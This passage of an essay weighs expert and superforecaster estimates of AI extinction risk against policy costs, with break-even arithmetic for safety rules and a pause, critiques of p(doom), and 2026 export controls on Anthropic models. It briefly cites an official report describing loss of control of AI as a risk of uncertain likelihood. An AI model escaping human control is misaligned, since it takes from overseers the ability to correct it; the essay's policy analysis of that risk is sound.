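Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that work for a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander replied on AI Snake Oil, the blog where the essay appeared, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Englander also argued that a sensible policy should work if the risk is high.

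A government that ignores the estimates still implicitly assumes something about the probability. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and reduce the chance of extinction by a tenth, and the government values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of extinction is above 1 in 80,000. A government that accepts the other figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that.

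The same arithmetic shows when the quality of a pooled estimate matters. Both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are far above 1 in 80,000, so a government could adopt the rule without deciding between them. If the only way to get the same reduction were a pause in AI development that cost $10 trillion, the pause would be worth its cost only if the probability were above 1.25%. The hypothetical panel with 20 experts gave 0.6% and the one with 80 gave 2.0%, so the decision to pause would depend on how many experts were on the panel.

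Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of calculation because, when the stakes are human extinction, even a tiny made-up probability can justify almost any expense. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinitesimal chance of God's existence is reason enough to believe. The reduction of a tenth is also a guess, and perhaps a worse one than the probability of extinction. Another reader of the essay pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk, while p(doom) combines the danger with everything people will do about it. An expert might give a low figure because she expects strict regulation, and a politician might then cite her figure as a reason not to regulate.

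The reply shows that a decision implies some judgment about probability, but it doesn't make the experts' numbers reliable. In practice, a government can first work out how high the risk would have to be for a measure to be worthwhile, and then ask whether a different but reasonable mix of experts would move the estimate across that threshold.

Some official assessments already avoid a pooled figure. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads and which Saeri and colleagues cite for its catalogue of threats, describes losing control of AI in its 2026 edition as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. It attributes experts' disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. It also says that it is hard to decide how likely a loss of control would have to be before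 governments should require precautions. Describing the disagreement avoids false precision, but ministers still have to choose that threshold.

Governments can also act on what a model can do now, which officials can defend without a forecast for 2100. On 12 June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls. In LEAP's survey, which closed two days earlier, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Those who expected a restriction soon cited Anthropic's decision to withhold an earlier Mythos model and new enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act. Those who expected one later thought that companies'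 voluntary restraint would replace government action, or that governments would regulate how people use AI rather than what companies release.
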